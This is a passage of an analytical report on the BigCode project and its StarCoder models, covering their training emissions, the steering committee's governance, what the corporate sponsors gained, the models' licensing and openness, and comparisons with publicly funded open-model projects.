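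The idle figure is uncertain. A separate 2022 study of BLOOM's footprint put the total at 50.5 tonnes. If both studies attribute the same amounts to training and manufacturing, idle consumption in that study was about 15 tonnes, a third of the figure in the other paper. Even at the lower ratio, idle power would add around 10 tonnes to StarCoderBase's footprint. Some of this probably overlaps with the power for the rest of the server, so adding the two corrections would count the overlap twice.

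Trial runs are probably the largest omission. Scope3, a company that measures the emissions of digital advertising, uses figures in its methodology that put BLOOM's smaller and intermediate models at 35.8 tonnes and its final run at 24.7. Morrison and colleagues kept fuller records for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Their 2025 study counted 493 tonnes: 312 from the final training runs, 159 from 813 development runs and 22 from manufacturing.

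Development's share has since grown. For the institute's Olmo 3 models, Morrison, Smith and Strubell found that the final runs caused 647 of about 4,251 tonnes, and that development took 82% of the GPU-hours, excluding synthetic data generation. Much of the increase came from extra training stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. StarCoder2 had no such stages, so a fairer comparison is with Olmo 3's initial training, where development took 68.5%.

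SantaCoder's trial runs used 3.5 times as many GPU-hours as its final run. For Olmo 3, the ratio was 2.2 for initial training and 4.6 for development as a whole. Lozhkov and colleagues mention preliminary experiments with StarCoder2's design, vocabulary and fill-in-the-middle training, but do not give the GPU-hours. If StarCoder2's development emitted half as much as its final runs, as in the 2025 OLMo study, it would add about 60 tonnes to the estimated 120. At Olmo 3's initial-training ratio, it would add about 260. Both figures are speculative, and BigCode could have saved effort by reusing what it learned from StarCoder.

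Keeping such records need not take much work. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reconstructs the whole development of Moshi, a model from the French laboratory Kyutai, and finds that 13% of the runs used nearly 90% of the computing. If BigCode's experiments followed a similar pattern, a list of its largest trial runs would have covered most of the missing GPU-hours.

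## Company sponsorship and the "open scientific collaboration" label

BigCode called itself an open scientific collaboration. According to Hughes and colleagues, this meant that researchers anywhere could apply to join, and that members did the technical work in working groups and task forces open to any member. The project also published its datasets, models and experiments for others to reuse.

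BigCode mostly worked the way it said it would. Outsiders can download the code and the weights (a model's learned parameters) and check what went into the training data. The team made the dashboards of its first training runs public in November 2022. In its 2022 invitation, ServiceNow also promised to show participants the scientific plan and ask for comments before running expensive experiments, but the two host companies kept the final say.

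### Who could join and who decided

By 4 May 2023, BigCode had 675 participants from 62 countries. About a third (222) were in the United States, and India came next with 60. Hughes and colleagues count 629 participants as members of the research community. The rest were probably guest experts the project invited into particular discussions.

Because applicants needed a professional research background, most of the programmers whose public code went into the training data could not join. They could still have their code removed from future versions of the dataset, and in early 2023 Britain's Alan Turing Institute helped run two public workshops on how people felt about this use of their code. According to ServiceNow's 2024 account, participants wanted to know when their code was being used and to have a choice about it.

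Membership had passed 1,200 by February 2024. Lozhkov and colleagues count 417 of these members, about a third, as active in the project's online tools between 27 October 2023 and 24 February 2024, while StarCoder2 was in development. They do not define "active", so the figure may include people who posted a single message. Their paper has authors from more than 30 organisations, but seven of the first eight worked for ServiceNow, Hugging Face or NVIDIA. If they are listed by contribution, as is usual in this field, company staff did much of the central work.

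Harm de Vries of ServiceNow and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face jointly led the steering committee that ran the project. A core team of three more people from each company supported them. Three people later joined the core team, and their affiliations in the StarCoder2 paper suggest that they too worked for ServiceNow or Hugging Face.

The committee set the research strategy and publication goals and oversaw all the working groups. Members could propose and lead new groups only with the committee's approval. If a working group could not settle a question, its leader first tried to resolve it through discussion, and the committee broke any remaining tie. Hughes and colleagues describe this tie-breaking as a last resort, but according to ServiceNow's 2024 account, the committee made the final decisions, which sped things up. It is unclear how often the committee overruled anyone.

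ServiceNow and Hugging Face made some of the most important choices without putting them to a working group. They had agreed on the scope of the work, and on the goal of matching Codex, before they invited anyone else. They must also have chosen the cluster for StarCoder, since nobody else in the project was offering one.

Members had some influence over the training plans. In April 2023 de Vries published an analysis of how much extra computation a smaller model needs in training to match a larger one's quality, and Hughes and colleagues credit discussions in the training working group with inspiring it. The StarCoder2 team then cited the analysis and trained fairly small models on far more text than the standard rule for compute-efficient training recommends. An idea from the working group therefore helped shape the next generation of models, although it did so through de Vries, one of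 the project's two leaders. Training smaller models also suited the sponsors, because such models are cheaper to run in a product.

### What the sponsors gained

On 26 July 2023, twelve weeks after StarCoder's release, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that ServiceNow had made a proprietary version of the model, which powered new features for summarising support cases and writing code. A limited set of customers already had access. By the time of its 2024 account, ServiceNow was using three models from the StarCoder family that it had trained further on data from its own platform: one for summaries, one for turning written instructions into code, and one for turning them into workflows.

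ServiceNow reported a 52% gain from this work, but the figure is hard to interpret. Lozhkov and colleagues first describe it as a rise in developer productivity from the text-to-code model alone. Later in the paper they attribute it to the text-to-code and text-to-workflow models together, and describe it as a gain in "productivity and speed of innovation", as ServiceNow does. The paper traces the number to coverage of the company's earnings. Neither account explains how ServiceNow measured the gain, and it is unclear whether the developers were ServiceNow's own staff or customers who program on its platform. The figure is good evidence that ServiceNow saw commercial value in the model, but it only weakly supports claims about how useful the model was.

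Hugging Face supplied the computing for StarCoder, so ServiceNow's product benefited from another company's spending. But other companies could use the model on the same royalty-free terms. VMware, for example, adapted StarCoder to its preferred coding style. ServiceNow's main advantages over them were probably its early say in what kind of model the project built and its staff's detailed knowledge of that model.

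Hugging Face's gains were less direct. It built a chat assistant, StarChat, from StarCoder. The BigCode models also brought users to its website, where they had to share contact details and accept a licence before downloading StarCoder. Lozhkov and colleagues report millions of downloads across BigCode's models and data.

Hugging Face probably also learned things from BigCode that it could use elsewhere. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that build open language models. The projects included BigCode's predecessor, BigScience, but not BigCode itself. A BigScience participant said that lessons from that project had influenced Hugging Face's website and its software for handling datasets and running models.

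StarCoder2 gave NVIDIA a chance to demonstrate its training software, NeMo, on a model that other companies would use. The ServiceNow joint release of February 2024 recommends NeMo and a Hugging Face tool for adapting the models, and says developers can try the 15B model through NVIDIA's own service. On its page for the model, NVIDIA lists only its H100 chips as supported hardware. ServiceNow was already an NVIDIA customer, having used the company's DGX Cloud to train its version of the first StarCoder, according to SiliconANGLE.

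### Does openness reduce dependence on those who own the computers?

Critics of "open" AI argue that publishing a model leaves much of the power with those who already had it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) summarises their case: even when anyone can use a model or its code, few can afford the computers needed to build one, so the owners of those computers still decide what gets built. They can also benefit from the community's unpaid work, and the tools they control can become the defaults for everyone else. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that unequal access to computing, data and expertise creates hierarchies even among people who work in the open.

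BigCode's volunteers gave a great deal of time, but they had no computers on which to train a large model. In ordinary open-source software, contributors who fall out with a project's leaders can copy the code and carry on without them, which limits how far leaders can ignore contributors. Dissatisfied BigCode members could also have copied the data, code and weights, but training a new StarCoder would have required roughly a million dollars' worth of computing time.

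The criticism is weaker for people who only want to adapt a model. VMware's changes to StarCoder fit in a 150-megabyte file, while the model itself takes up 70 gigabytes. This kind of adaptation needs a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model, so many university groups could afford it. BigCode therefore left outsiders free to use and modify what the companies had built, but gave them little say in what the companies would build next.

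NVIDIA does not seem to have taken over BigCode, although it did most of the computation for StarCoder2. The joint release still names only ServiceNow and Hugging Face as BigCode's stewards, and NVIDIA offers the 15B model under BigCode's licence rather than one of its own. The companies have not published their agreement, so NVIDIA may have had more influence than this suggests.

### How far disclosure answers the criticism

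BigCode's best defence is how much it disclosed. It does not fit the "open-washing" that Smith and colleagues describe, in which companies market a system as open while withholding what others would need to examine or reuse it. Critics can describe BigCode's dependence on company computers in detail largely because the project published the figures.

Researchers at Stanford checked many of these disclosures. In the May 2024 edition of its Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford CRFM gave StarCoder a point for each of the following:

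- the amount of computation
- the type and number of chips
- the owner of the hardware
- the energy used
- the carbon emissions

The points are useful for checking that the information exists, but not that it is right. Hugging Face is listed as the hardware's owner, but more likely rented it from Amazon. Stanford CRFM also gave a point for environmental effects beyond carbon, reasoning that readers could compare the efficiency of the Montreal and Amazon data centres using their power usage effectiveness (PUE). BigCode used a PUE of 1.2 for both, so readers cannot make that comparison. The Montreal figure was an assumption, and the Amazon figure was an average across the company's data centres.

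The index prompted some of the disclosure. Stanford CRFM marks the total number of arithmetic operations as new information that BigCode supplied for the 2024 edition, a year after StarCoder's release. The figure was convenient but added little, because the project had already published the GPU-hours.

None of those five points required BigCode to disclose who decided how to use the computing or what it cost, and the project never disclosed the cost. Its disclosures are a good answer to the complaint that "open" projects hide how they work, but not to the complaint about dependence, because knowing who owns a cluster does not give anyone else access to it.

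### The licence and the word "open"

BigCode released its models under versions of the OpenRAIL-M licence, which lets people use, change and share them without paying royalties but forbids certain uses, such as generating malware. Anyone who shares a model must impose similar restrictions and include similar documentation.

These restrictions keep the models outside the best-known definition of open-source AI. Smith and colleagues explain that the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires that people can use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and StarCoder does not meet this requirement. BigCode did exceed the definition's requirement for training data, because it let people download StarCoder's training data when a sufficiently detailed description would have been enough.

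The companies were usually careful in describing how open the models were. Their joint release calls StarCoder2 "open-access", not open-source. Hughes and colleagues write more loosely that the project releases its models under "permissive licenses", a term programmers normally use only for licences with very few conditions.

The restrictions do not obviously protect the sponsors' businesses. Linåker and colleagues note that Meta's licence for its Llama models requires companies above a certain number of users to get special permission. BigCode's licence targets harmful uses instead, and ServiceNow's competitors can build products on StarCoder. Lozhkov and colleagues concede that the licence will not stop people with malicious intent, who can run the model on their own machines. BigCode gave up some of its claim to be open, and the gain in safety was probably modest.

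### Publicly funded models

Some projects have trained open models on public supercomputers as an alternative to company sponsorship. The operators gain a demanding test of their machines. The table compares BigCode with three of these projects, based on interviews by Linåker and colleagues.

| Project | Computers | Who made the main decisions | Who could take part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BigCode | ServiceNow, Hugging Face and later NVIDIA | Steering committee led by the two host companies | Researchers who applied |
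| BigScience (BLOOM) | Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer | Hugging Face | 200 to 300 people by invitation, then an open call |
| OpenGPT-X (Teuken-7B) | Publicly funded computers in Germany | Partners under a grant agreement, led by the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS | Ten German organisations |
| SpeakLeash (Bielik) | Cyfronet, a Polish supercomputing centre | The foundation's founders | Volunteers, mainly on data and tools |

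BLOOM makes the most useful comparison, because Hugging Face coordinated that project too. French public funds subsidised the computing, but only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief scientific officer had the final say. Between 12 and 45 of its employees worked on the project full time. More than 1,000 volunteers took part, yet public computing gave them no more formal power than BigCode's members had. If anything, BigCode spread control slightly more widely, since two companies had to agree. (One of the four authors of the interview study works for Hugging Face, though its account of the company's control over BigScience is hardly flattering.)

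Linåker and colleagues class BigScience as a "company-sponsored grassroots" project, in which volunteers do much of the work but the sponsoring company has a large influence and sometimes the final say. That description also fits BigCode well. "Open scientific collaboration" accurately describes who could take part and what they produced, but "company-sponsored grassroots" better describes who was in charge.

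Public money can make a project harder to join. OpenGPT-X's grant agreement defined each partner's role, and AI Singapore, a national programme based at a university, requires contracts for most outside contributions. BigCode asked only for a research background and some time. But public funding also creates a duty to taxpayers that companies do not have. A developer at Fraunhofer IAIS told the interviewers that publishing Teuken-7B was a way to give something back, and that training it took 800,000 GPU-hours, not counting experiments. That is about 2.4 times as many as StarCoder took, though the two projects may have used different chips.

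Linåker and colleagues found that non-profit research institutes such as the Allen Institute for AI also rely heavily on partners and donors, who gain some informal influence in return. A project that wants to train a large model needs a backer with a great deal of computing power or money, and its obligations depend on who that backer is.

### BigCode since StarCoder2

Since StarCoder2, the project's published work seems to have moved from training large models to testing models made by others. Hugging Face hosts the BigCode tools, including BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems with a public leaderboard. It still hosts the tool that lets programmers check whether their code is in the training data.

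*BigCodeArena* (2025) introduced a website where people compare code written by different models. The site runs the code, so users can judge what it does without reading it closely. The paper gives a contact at Monash University in Australia as well as BigCode's own address, and lists at least 28 affiliations, including ServiceNow Research, Hugging Face and NVIDIA. Staff from all three sponsors were therefore still contributing to work under the BigCode name in October 2025. The affiliations do not show whether the companies also paid for the site.

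This change of direction fits what Linåker and colleagues found across other projects. Outsiders can contribute to tests and evaluation tools fairly easily, because the work divides into independent pieces and needs much less computing than training a base model, which is far more centralised. An academic group can lead a project like BigCodeArena, but a successor to StarCoder2 would again need computing power from a company or a public supercomputer.

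Hugging Face has continued the data work under its own name. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that the company collected 113.7 terabytes of raw data for its 2026 version of The Stack, much more than was collected for BigCode's last version.
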